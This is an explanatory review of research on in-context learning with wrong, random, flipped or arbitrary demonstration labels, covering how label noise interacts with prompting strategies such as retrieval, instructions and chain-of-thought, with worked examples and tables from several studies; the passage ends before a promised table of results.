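# Do prompting strategies that help with correctly labelled examples still help when the labels are wrong or reversed?

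## What are demonstrations, label conditions and prompting strategies?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. People use it by writing a prompt, which the model then continues. A prompt can contain only a question or an instruction, or it can also include a few worked examples of the task. These examples are called demonstrations, and each pairs an input with its label or answer. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in-context learning for a model's use of demonstrations. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Despite the name, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it met in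 training.

A prompting strategy is a change to the prompt meant to improve the answers, such as adding more demonstrations or telling the model to reason before it answers. Researchers mostly measure such strategies with correctly labelled demonstrations. Real collections of examples contain mistakes, and some users relabel examples on purpose, so it matters whether gains measured with correct labels also hold for these examples.

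### One prompt, five sets of labels

Here is a small prompt for sorting film reviews.

> Review: The acting is superb and the ending moved me. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back. Label: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film for the whole family. Label: positive
>
> Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat. Label: negative
>
> Review: I would gladly watch it again tomorrow. Label:

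The first four lines are demonstrations and the last is the query. In the usual set-up, which *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) writes out formally, the model's answer is the label y with the highest probability P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x). Here x₁ to x_k are the demonstrations' inputs, y₁ to y_k are their labels, k is the number of demonstrations (four in this example), and x is the query. Without the demonstrations, the probability is P(y | x), and the label with the highest probability is the model's prior, which for this query is presumably "positive".

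Now leave every review alone and rewrite only the labels. The rule for setting them is the label condition.

| Review | Correct | Random | One in four wrong | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb acting | positive | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| Two hours lost | negative | positive | negative | positive | foo |
| Warm, funny film | positive | negative | negative | negative | bar |
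| Senseless plot | negative | negative | negative | positive | foo |

Random labels are chosen without regard to the input. Min and colleagues draw each one from the set of possible labels with equal chances, which for film reviews amounts to a coin toss. In this example, the tosses left two of the four labels right, and they would leave all four right one time in sixteen. The share of wrong labels depends on how many labels the task has. With m possible labels, a uniform draw is wrong (m − 1)/m of the time, which is half the time for two labels and four fifths of the time for five. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, instead shuffle the existing answers among the questions, which keeps the number of each answer the same.

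When only some labels are wrong, the noise rate is the share of labels that the experimenter has replaced with wrong ones. Min and colleagues fix the number of wrong labels in each prompt, so a noise rate of 25% with four demonstrations means exactly one wrong label. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, mostly corrupt the pool of labelled examples from which demonstrations are drawn. If a user draws four demonstrations at random from a large pool with 25% wrong labels, about 32% of prompts contain no wrong label, 42% contain one and 26% contain two or more. Two experiments that both report "25% noise" can therefore give the model rather different prompts. Kang and colleagues also choose each wrong label at random, with equal probability, from all the other labels, whereas confusable noise uses the classes most similar to the true one.

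Flipped labels are all wrong, but they follow one consistent rule. With two classes, each label has only one wrong alternative, so "0% correct" and "flipped" describe the same prompt. With three or more classes, the two can differ because wrong labels need not follow a rule. Wang and colleagues therefore use a fixed one-to-one mapping from each original answer to a wrong one. Flipping 50% of the labels in a two-class task amounts to using random labels, as Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*.

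The last column also comes from Wei and colleagues, who write "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Each label still consistently matches one sentiment, but the words have no meaning of their own. The demonstrations contradict the model's prior in the flipped column, whereas in the foo/bar column the prior favours neither label, because nothing in training connects a warm, funny film with "bar".

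Rewriting labels in this way leaves much of the prompt intact. Min and colleagues separate four parts of demonstrations: which input goes with which label, what kind of text the inputs are, which labels exist, and the format of input followed by label. Flipping correct labels changes only which input goes with which label. Replacing correct labels with foo/bar keeps that pairing but changes which labels exist. So a prompt whose labels are all wrong still shows the model that the task concerns film reviews and that the answer is one of two words.

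### Where such labels come from

Human error is the most mundane source of wrong labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, list subjective tasks, tired or inattentive annotators and thin guidelines among the causes. They rechecked samples from four datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another, and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. The rate was lower for film reviews. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paid workers to check them, which confirmed errors in 2.9% of the IMDB film reviews they examined. That figure is a lower bound, because nobody checked the reviews that the algorithm did not flag.

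Even if each demonstration independently has only a 2.9% chance of a wrong label, a prompt with four demonstrations contains an error about 11% of the time, and a prompt with a hundred contains one about 95% of the time. Kang and colleagues likewise note that some wrong labels are unavoidable in prompts with around a thousand demonstrations. People who assemble prompts automatically may never look at the examples. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) advise anyone who builds prompts from large, possibly inaccurate datasets to consider studying how label quality affects the results.

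Because human labelling is expensive, some demonstrations use labels written by a model. *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small hand-labelled set, has a language model label a selection of further examples, and draws demonstrations from both. The model's labelling mistakes can therefore end up in the demonstrations, and they are probably not evenly spread. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists difficulty telling categories apart as their number grows among the recurring errors of model annotators. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a second, independent labeller disagreed with the existing label 33 times on multiple-choice questions. In 18 of those cases (55%), it chose the option already marked as the easiest to confuse with the existing label. Chance would have given about 27%, though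 33 cases are few. Northcutt and colleagues found that the human errors in their datasets were mainly systematic too. Replacing labels uniformly at random is therefore convenient for experimenters but does not closely match real mistakes.

Some errors are deliberate. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026), a study of models built to classify texts by scoring the probability of each answer on a fixed list, cites earlier work on attackers who poison demonstrations or the collections from which a system retrieves them. Unlike someone who mislabels an example by accident, an attacker can choose both the example and its wrong label.

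A label that looks wrong to an outsider can be correct under a website's moderation policy, such as "allowed" on a rude post. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE* that one policy may forbid what another permits or even promotes. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) test a way of conveying such rules by showing a model earlier moderation decisions and asking it to generalise from them. Experimenters use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" to test whether a model can work from the pairing of inputs and labels alone.

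### Two aims and two ways of scoring

A label that looks wrong can be a mistake or an instruction. A user whose examples contain mistakes still wants the true answer, while a user who has redefined the task wants the model to follow the examples, even where they contradict what the words normally mean. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their experiments, treating the ordinary answer as correct when labels are randomised and the flipped answer as correct when labels are flipped.

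Each aim has its own scoring. Under true-label scoring, an answer is right if it matches the query's real label, and under demonstrated-label scoring, it is right if it follows the rule in the demonstrations. Suppose a model sees only film reviews with flipped labels, then answers "positive" to 30 out of 100 positive queries and "negative" to 30 out of 100 negative ones. Its true-label score is 30%. The other 70% of its answers follow the flipped rule, so its demonstrated-label score is 70%. Which score is appropriate depends on what the user meant by the labels.

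The subtraction works only when there are two classes and every answer is one of them. In a three-class task, an answer can match neither the true label nor the demonstrated one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a study of political texts that reassigns category definitions among the category names. It sorts predictions into four groups: those that follow the reassigned definition, those that keep the original label, those that name another valid label, and those that are not valid labels. If a model has merely become confused, its predictions fall into the last two groups, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

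Demonstrated-label scoring also requires the demonstrated labels to follow a rule. Random labels and scattered mistakes don't follow one, so true-label scoring is the sensible choice for them. The labels "foo" and "bar" do follow a rule, and it matches the true labels once "bar" is read as positive, so both scoring methods give the same result.

True-label scoring works only if someone knows the true labels. Northcutt and colleagues point out that a researcher can either add artificial errors to clean data, which makes the data less realistic, or use naturally noisy data and then score the answers against noisy labels. Min and colleagues and Kang and colleagues deliberately corrupt published labels. In such experiments, "correct" means "as published", and a few of the published labels will be wrong.

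### Gain, and gain over what

For a label condition c, the gain of a strategy is

G(c) = (accuracy with the strategy in c) − (accuracy without it in c).

Both terms use the same queries and the same scoring. A paper that tests a strategy on clean demonstrations reports G(correct). What a user with a faulty or redefined set of examples needs is G(c) for that set, and the question is whether G(correct) tells us G(c), in size or at least in sign. (The difference between the two gains is the interaction.)

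The choice of scoring can turn a gain into a loss. In the two-class flipped condition, the demonstrated-label score is 100 minus the true-label score, so a gain under one scoring is an equal loss under the other. For example, if a strategy lowers true-label accuracy from 40% to 30%, the same answers raise demonstrated-label accuracy from 60% to 70%. The strategy is worse for a user who wants true answers and better for one who wants the model to follow the new rule.

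"Without it" hides a choice as well. The comparison prompt might be zero-shot, or it might contain ordinary demonstrations that nobody selected with special care. Wang and colleagues measure gain against the prompt with no demonstrations, and Bodner's name for a request with nothing added is the "bare call". Mishra and colleagues compare methods of choosing demonstrations with each other as well as with prompts that have none. With some invented accuracies, in percent under true-label scoring, the trouble is easy to see:

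| Prompt | Correct labels | One in four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80 | 80 |
| Four demonstrations picked at random | 84 | 72 |
| The four most similar demonstrations | 88 | 76 |

Choosing similar demonstrations gains 4 points over random ones in both columns, so a researcher who compares those two rows would conclude that wrong labels do not harm the strategy. Compared with zero-shot, the same strategy gains 8 points with correct labels and loses 4 with partly wrong ones. Both calculations are right, but the first helps in choosing which demonstrations to use and the second in deciding whether to use any. The zero-shot score is the same in both columns because the prompt contains no labels to corrupt. It would change if answers were scored against a flipped rule, because a model that identifies real sentiment correctly 80% of the time would score only 20% before seeing any flipped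 examples. Demonstrations that merely reduced the model to guessing would then raise its score to 50%, an apparent gain of 30 points.

### The strategies in question

Schulhoff and colleagues catalogue 58 text-based prompting techniques. Most of what bears on labels falls into four families.

The number of demonstrations is the simplest thing to change. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, about as many as would fit into GPT-3's prompt. Models that accept longer prompts have room for hundreds or thousands. Each added demonstration also adds a label, which may be right or wrong.

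Researchers usually choose demonstrations by retrieving the examples most similar to the query. A typical procedure turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, ranks the pool by closeness to the query, and copies the nearest few examples into the prompt. A text can be close to the query and still have the wrong label, so this retrieval offers no protection against mislabelled examples. Mishra and colleagues attach the labels only after ranking. They also test a variant that retrieves within each category separately, so that every category appears even when its closest example is not very close. Other methods select varied examples.

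Added instructions range from a single line that names the task to a full set of category definitions. When the labels are wrong, an instruction can contradict the demonstrations, for example by giving the true meaning of each label or warning that some examples contain errors. A user who has redefined the task can instead write out the new rule, so that the instruction matches the examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. One version only adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." Another includes worked reasoning in the demonstrations, where "wrong" can mean a wrong final answer, a faulty intermediate step, or both. Some prompts deliberately include faulty reasoning, marked as such, next to a sound version to show the model what to avoid. This differs from presenting a wrong label as correct.

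## Does it matter to a model whether the labels are correct?

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that correct labels matter little. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and ran each in two ways. The direct method scores how likely each label is given the input, while the channel method scores how likely the input is given each label. For a film review, the channel method compares how well "positive" and "negative" predict the review's text. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and each prompt held 16 randomly chosen demonstrations.

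Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The classification scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and averages the results over the classes. Even prompts with only wrong labels usually beat prompts with no demonstrations. With only wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

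Min and colleagues changed other parts of the demonstrations one at a time to see which ones helped. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most about 2 with the channel method, where the model does not have to produce a label. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels did about as badly as no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the two are laid out, and that the model has already learned the connection between texts and labels in training. If so, someone with unlabelled texts could attach random labels to them and get most of the benefit.

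Two of the paper's results call for caution. With GPT-J on a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points. And in classification, three of the models run with the direct method did no better than guessing on many datasets, even with correct labels. Random labels can't make a model that is already guessing do worse, so these cases bring the average loss closer to zero.

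### What the averages hid

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at datasets one by one. On a collection of hate speech, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. For each of 17 classification datasets they then fitted a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s,

where s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ is what they call sensitivity. It averaged about 0.31 in their set-up, so ten percentage points fewer correct labels cost about three points of accuracy. On this line, random labels in a two-class task (half of them wrong) would cost about 15 points, several times Min and colleagues' average. The slopes for single datasets ran from slightly below zero to 0.815.

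Part of the disagreement comes from seemingly minor experimental choices. Yoo and colleagues reproduced a small effect when they used the channel method, macro-F1 and five datasets, but found a much larger one with the direct method, accuracy and all 17 datasets. The channel method, a longer task description in the prompt, and calibration, which corrects the label probabilities for a model's general bias towards certain labels, all lowered sensitivity to label correctness. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 raised it. The datasets with the lowest slopes were mostly ones on which the models struggled to classify at all, which fits the suspicion about guessing.

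Part of the 80-point gap may also come from a change in how often each label appears. In a collection where most posts are harmless, corrupting the labels changes their proportions, and a model can pick up the new proportions without learning anything from how posts and labels are paired. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations. Sensitivity on the unbalanced datasets fell but stayed substantial, at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.31 for GPT-J.

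They also propose a ratio for comparing tasks:

(correct − random) / (correct − zero-shot).

If a model scores 60 with no demonstrations, 75 with random labels and 80 with correct ones, the ratio is (80 − 75)/(80 − 60), or 0.25. Because the ratio is capped at 1, it is the same whether demonstrations with random labels merely stop helping or push the model below its zero-shot score.

A comparison with ordinary training puts these losses in proportion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, gave three models the same 16 examples in two ways: as demonstrations in a prompt, and as training data for adjusting the weights (supervised learning). They replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. These are the average macro-F1 scores over six datasets:

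| Noise rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, in context | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| GPT2-XL, in context | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GPT-J, in context | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, supervised | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 |

Wrong labels lowered scores in every row, and all three models were less sensitive to them with in-context learning than with supervised learning, though only slightly for GPT-J. Only GPT-J's results support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more sensitive. It lost 17.9 points between the first column and the last, while the middle model lost 6.5, less than the smallest one's 8.5. GPT-J also received its demonstrations in a different layout from the other two, so size may not be the only cause of its larger drop. The scores are low throughout and vary a lot between runs, so small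 differences in the table mean little.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer a way to make sense of these results. They separate two things that demonstrations can do. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from the inputs and the labels, and then answers from its prior. In task learning, it picks up the connection between inputs and labels from the demonstrations themselves. A model that only recognises tasks would satisfy

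P(y | x, pairs of inputs and labels) = P(y | x, the inputs, the labels),

which means that shuffling the labels among the inputs would leave its answers unchanged.

With correct labels, a model can both recognise the task and learn it from the examples. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues also tested random labels, which should leave only recognition, and unrelated labels such as numbers or letters, which should leave only learning. For the unrelated labels, they removed every description of the task from the prompt. They also reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt, because even "0" turned out to be associated with the negative class. They ran all three conditions on 16 datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

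With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. When unrelated symbols replaced the labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they saw, while large models improved steadily as they saw more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with these symbols as with correct labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

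On this account, Min and colleagues and their critics mostly studied different ranges of model size and number of demonstrations. A small model with few demonstrations mainly recognises the task, so wrong labels reduce its performance only a little. With larger models and more demonstrations, correct labels help more but random labels do not, so the gap between them widens. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adds that recognising the task and learning it from the labels compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

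Random and unrelated labels do not fully separate recognition from learning. Random labels isolate recognition only in a model that ignores how inputs and labels are paired. A model that learns from the pairing also learns something false from random labels, so its score may understate how well it recognises the task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a problem with unrelated labels too. A model might infer that "1" stands for "positive" and then use what it learned about sentiment in training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. To demonstrate learning, an experiment needs a task whose answers the model cannot have seen in training.

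### Longer prompts, probabilities and private messages

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built such a task and also repeated the random-label experiment in more detail. They used LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on nine classification tasks. They measured performance at every number of demonstrations, from none to as many as the prompt could hold, and averaged over 500 random draws of demonstrations. A single pass over a long prompt can cover every number of demonstrations, because a language model computes a prediction at every position, and its prediction for each label is based only on the demonstrations before it. They drew random labels from the training set's labels, which keeps roughly the usual proportions and so avoids the problem Yoo and colleagues had with unbalanced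 datasets.

Besides accuracy, Kossen and colleagues measured log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The table shows how much LLaMa-2-70B's log-likelihood fell when random labels replaced correct ones in the longest prompts. The last column converts each drop into a ratio of probabilities, assuming natural logarithms. A ratio of 0.60 means that the true label typically received 60% of the probability it had with correct labels.

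| Task | Loss in log-likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hate speech | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| News topics | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Matching medical questions | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Entailment between sentences (RTE) | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 0.18 | 0.84 |

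The model did worse on every task, but accuracy doesn't always show this. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.57, the model still answers "positive". On film reviews, only one of the Falcon models lost much accuracy with random labels, although log-likelihood fell for all of them. Accuracy fell more often in the LLaMa and LLaMa-2 models, sometimes nearly to the level of guessing. A drop from 0.95 to 0.57 may not matter to a user who reads only the final answer, but it matters in a system that acts only on confident answers. It also makes the answer easier to change with further bad examples.

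Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- They did not measure probabilities, which react to random labels before accuracy does.
- They used 16 demonstrations, and the damage grows as prompts get longer.
- Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, where random labels can do little harm.

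The first and last reasons seem solid, and Min and colleagues' own remark about guessing supports the last. The second needs a qualification, because Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in a side experiment and the loss mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But that experiment used two of the smaller models, which, by Pan and colleagues' account, would learn little from extra labels. The evidence on model size is mixed. Kossen and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models, as did Pan and colleagues, but Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity levelled off at about 6 billion weights.

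For the task that no model could have learned in training, Kossen and colleagues took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack. They removed links, meeting notes and similar content, which left 58 messages by one author and 51 by the other, half of them no longer than 68 characters. The model had to identify who wrote each message. Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. Information about which writing habits belonged to which person could only come from the labels in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much models rely on labels when their prior already gives a good answer, which is the more common situation.

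### A selection method that worked equally well with random labels

A more recent result seems to support Min and colleagues. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a fast way to choose demonstrations. They run the model on a few reference prompts and record how its output would shift if the prompt changed slightly. From this they estimate how well many random groups of demonstrations would work, without running the model on each group. They then score each demonstration by the average result of the groups that contain it, and put the best ones in the prompt. In their main comparison, with DeepSeek-7B on the SST-2 film reviews, F1 was 91.6 with this method and 76.9 with randomly chosen demonstrations.

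In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested the method with true labels, labels the model had written itself, and randomly shuffled labels. With three demonstrations, DeepSeek-7B had the same accuracy in all three conditions, about 0.895 on SST-2 and about 0.742 on a set of customer reviews. They conclude that the content and structure of the demonstrations guide the model more than the labels do.

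This result is compatible with the rest of the evidence. Judging whether a review is positive is easy, and a model trained on the web has a strong prior about it. The model can learn little from the labels on three demonstrations, whether they are right or wrong. The comparison also measures only accuracy, and SST-2 is the dataset on which Kossen and colleagues saw probabilities fall while accuracy often held steady. Equal accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence about hard tasks, long prompts or confidence.

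The test has two further weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues give no zero-shot score. If DeepSeek-7B already reached 0.895 without demonstrations, the test would show only that three examples made no difference, whatever their labels. Second, the method chooses demonstrations by how well they help the model predict a separate set of correctly labelled examples. If the labels were shuffled before this selection, the method could have favoured demonstrations whose shuffled label happened to be right, or at least did no harm. A user with a mislabelled pool and no correctly labelled examples to check against would not have that protection.

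### Which models the evidence covers

The studies up to 2023 used models that are now old, most of which had no further training to follow instructions. Three papers from 2026 test newer but still fairly small models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, and reports the same weak effect of random labels as Min and colleagues. But when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of descriptions of dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often. With nonsense words as labels, the models gave the correct answer "dog" a probability below 0.2%. So the words used as labels strongly limit what a model will answer, even where it matters little which label goes with which example.

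Randomly chosen labels in a short prompt can all turn out the same. With two equally likely labels and four demonstrations, this happens in one prompt in eight. With 16 demonstrations, as in Min and colleagues' main experiments, it happens in about one in 33,000. An average over short prompts may therefore include some with only one label, although Liu did not test whether four identical labels are enough to cause the collapse.

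*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tests the effect of wrong labels on two models that process sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Shuffling the labels among the audio clips did not affect how well the models kept to the answer format, but it made their speech transcriptions worse. It did less harm on two other tasks, one with four possible answers and one with two. When there are only a few possible answers, shuffled examples still show what they are, but a transcript of the wrong recording shows little beyond the format. Most of the evidence on random labels comes from classification, so it may understate the harm in tasks with open-ended answers.

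The third paper, by Mishra and colleagues, mainly uses Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The claims in this debate therefore rest on models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and it is hard to extrapolate to those. Larger models learn more from labels, which should make wrong labels more harmful. They also tend to have better priors, and Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might detect that the answers in its prompt are random and answer randomly too.

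### What a gain with correct labels leaves open

When a strategy for choosing correctly labelled demonstrations raises accuracy, the gain could come from their texts or their labels. Mishra and colleagues found a case where much of the gain came from the labels. On two of their three political datasets, they answered each query with the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. This recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that retrieval had given Mistral-7B. When they changed the labels and kept the texts, the predictions of both models moved away from the original answers on all three datasets.

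The method of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reached the same accuracy on two sentiment datasets when the labels were shuffled. Both ways of choosing demonstrations look successful when tested only with correct labels, but mislabelled examples would probably harm the first much more. A gain measured with correct labels therefore does not show whether the labels produced it. To find out, an experimenter has to rerun the strategy and its baseline with the same texts and different labels.

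## When every label is flipped, do models follow the examples or their prior?

Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a rule that a model can learn. With two classes, accuracy against the true labels shows whether the model learned it. Take a model that normally classifies 90% of film reviews correctly. If it ignores the flipped demonstrations, its accuracy stays near 90%. If they only confuse it, its accuracy drops towards 50%, the level of guessing. If it adopts the flipped rule and applies it as well as the old one, its accuracy drops to 10%, because 90% of its answers now match the flipped labels.

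### The 2023 result on model size

Wei and colleagues ran this test on five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a two-class task. They flipped a growing share of the labels and scored 100 queries per dataset against the true labels. text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and for many it stayed above 50% even with every label flipped.

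The fall to 22.5% shows learning, because confusion alone would have stopped near 50%. To call most positive reviews negative, a model has to recognise which reviews are positive. For a rough measure, suppose text-davinci-002 could apply either rule with 90.3% accuracy. The share f of queries on which it followed the flipped rule then satisfies

90.3 · (1 − f) + 9.7 · f = 22.5,

which gives f ≈ 0.84. The model behaved as if it followed the examples on about five queries in six and its prior on the rest. This is an average over several datasets, so it may have followed the new rule almost always on some and much less on others.

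The paper's conclusion that large models can override their priors is partly true by definition. Wei and colleagues counted every GPT-3 model as "small" because the accuracy of even the largest, with about 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. PaLM offers a cleaner comparison because its three versions differ only in size. Its accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels.

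### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. With every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below the level of guessing. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to apply a rule that contradicted the usual meaning of the labels, but it had also made them better at learning a new rule from examples. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM, with 8 billion weights, beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. They conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from examples and the prior, but the prior more.

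A test with unrelated labels therefore can't replace a test with flipped ones, where the examples contradict the model's prior. The effect may also depend on the kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions too, and one of them, text-davinci-002, followed flipped labels on most queries.

Many of the same researchers then looked for a way to restore models' ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had reduced. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, argue that a model can often ignore the examples during instruction tuning, because the instruction and the label words already reveal the task. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, with no instructions and with the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words.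 To answer correctly, the model had to work out from the examples which symbol went with which kind of input.

Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, but it made the models much better at following them. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested the models on datasets they had not been trained on, using four demonstrations per class and demonstrated-label scoring. Average accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion, from far below 50% to close to it. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped rule on a few datasets, but on average they did not do significantly better than guessing, which suggests that neither the prior nor the examples now decided most answers.

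After this training, the smallest model also got worse at tasks with normal labels. Its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompt included instructions, and from 61.6% to 54.3% when it did not. The larger models gained between 0.8 and 4.2 points in the same two settings. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model may have overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge.

### Following the flipped rule with less confidence

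Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims in the 2023 account, that small models ignore flipped labels and that large ones override their priors. They repeated their random-label experiment with flipped labels, using the same models and prompt lengths, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the flipped rule. Accuracy rose clearly above guessing, and not only in the largest models. But the improvement levelled off, and the models remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels.

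They measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model gives one label all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum for two labels is ln 2, or about 0.69. The table shows how much higher the entropy was with flipped labels than with ordinary ones in the longest prompts.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Financial news | News topics |
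|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| LLaMa-2-70B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

If a model gives one of two labels a probability of 95%, its entropy is 0.20. Raising that entropy by 0.17 would lower the probability to about 88%, and raising it by 0.48 would lower it to about 58%. So on film reviews, the largest LLaMa-2 model lost fairly little certainty when the labels were flipped, while the two smaller ones lost a lot. Size did not help in the same way on the other two tasks, and on news topics the gap grew with size.

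Kossen and colleagues also tried the labels A and B. The models learned "A means negative" and "A means positive" about equally fast. They learned both more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. We would expect this order if a prior speeds learning when it agrees with the labels and slows it when it disagrees.

They conclude that examples in the prompt cannot fully overcome preferences from training. The evidence is good for the models and prompts they tested, but it doesn't establish the general claim, because they could test only as many examples as fit in the prompt. A longer prompt might narrow the remaining gap, although the flat curves give no particular reason to expect it. Adding a sentence announcing the flip helped at first but did not remove the gap.

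The order of the examples also affects which rule a model follows. Kossen and colleagues changed the rule partway through the prompt, from ordinary to flipped or the other way round. After equal numbers of examples of each rule, the models leaned towards whichever rule came last. Researchers testing prompts with half the labels flipped therefore have to shuffle the examples, or they may mistake an effect of order for an effect of the labels.

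### A score that could only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight small open models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on eight tasks, using one to eight demonstrations in total. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly 0% for every model on every task, which looks like a decisive negative result. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn to flip their labels from a few examples.

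The formula for this rate makes any other result impossible. Write y* for a query's true label, φ(y*) for its flipped label and ŷ for the model's answer. The semantic override rate is the share of queries for which

ŷ = y* and ŷ = φ(y*).

Both conditions can hold only if φ(y*) = y*, that is, if the flip leaves the label unchanged. In this study the flip always changes the label, because it swaps the two labels in two-class tasks and moves every label to the next one in tasks with three or four classes. A model would score 0% whether it followed the flipped rule perfectly, ignored it or guessed, so the zeros are not evidence of what the models learned.

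The informative measure is how often a model's answer agrees with the flipped label, which Krishna Kumar also reports. These are the results in percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with eight demonstrations:

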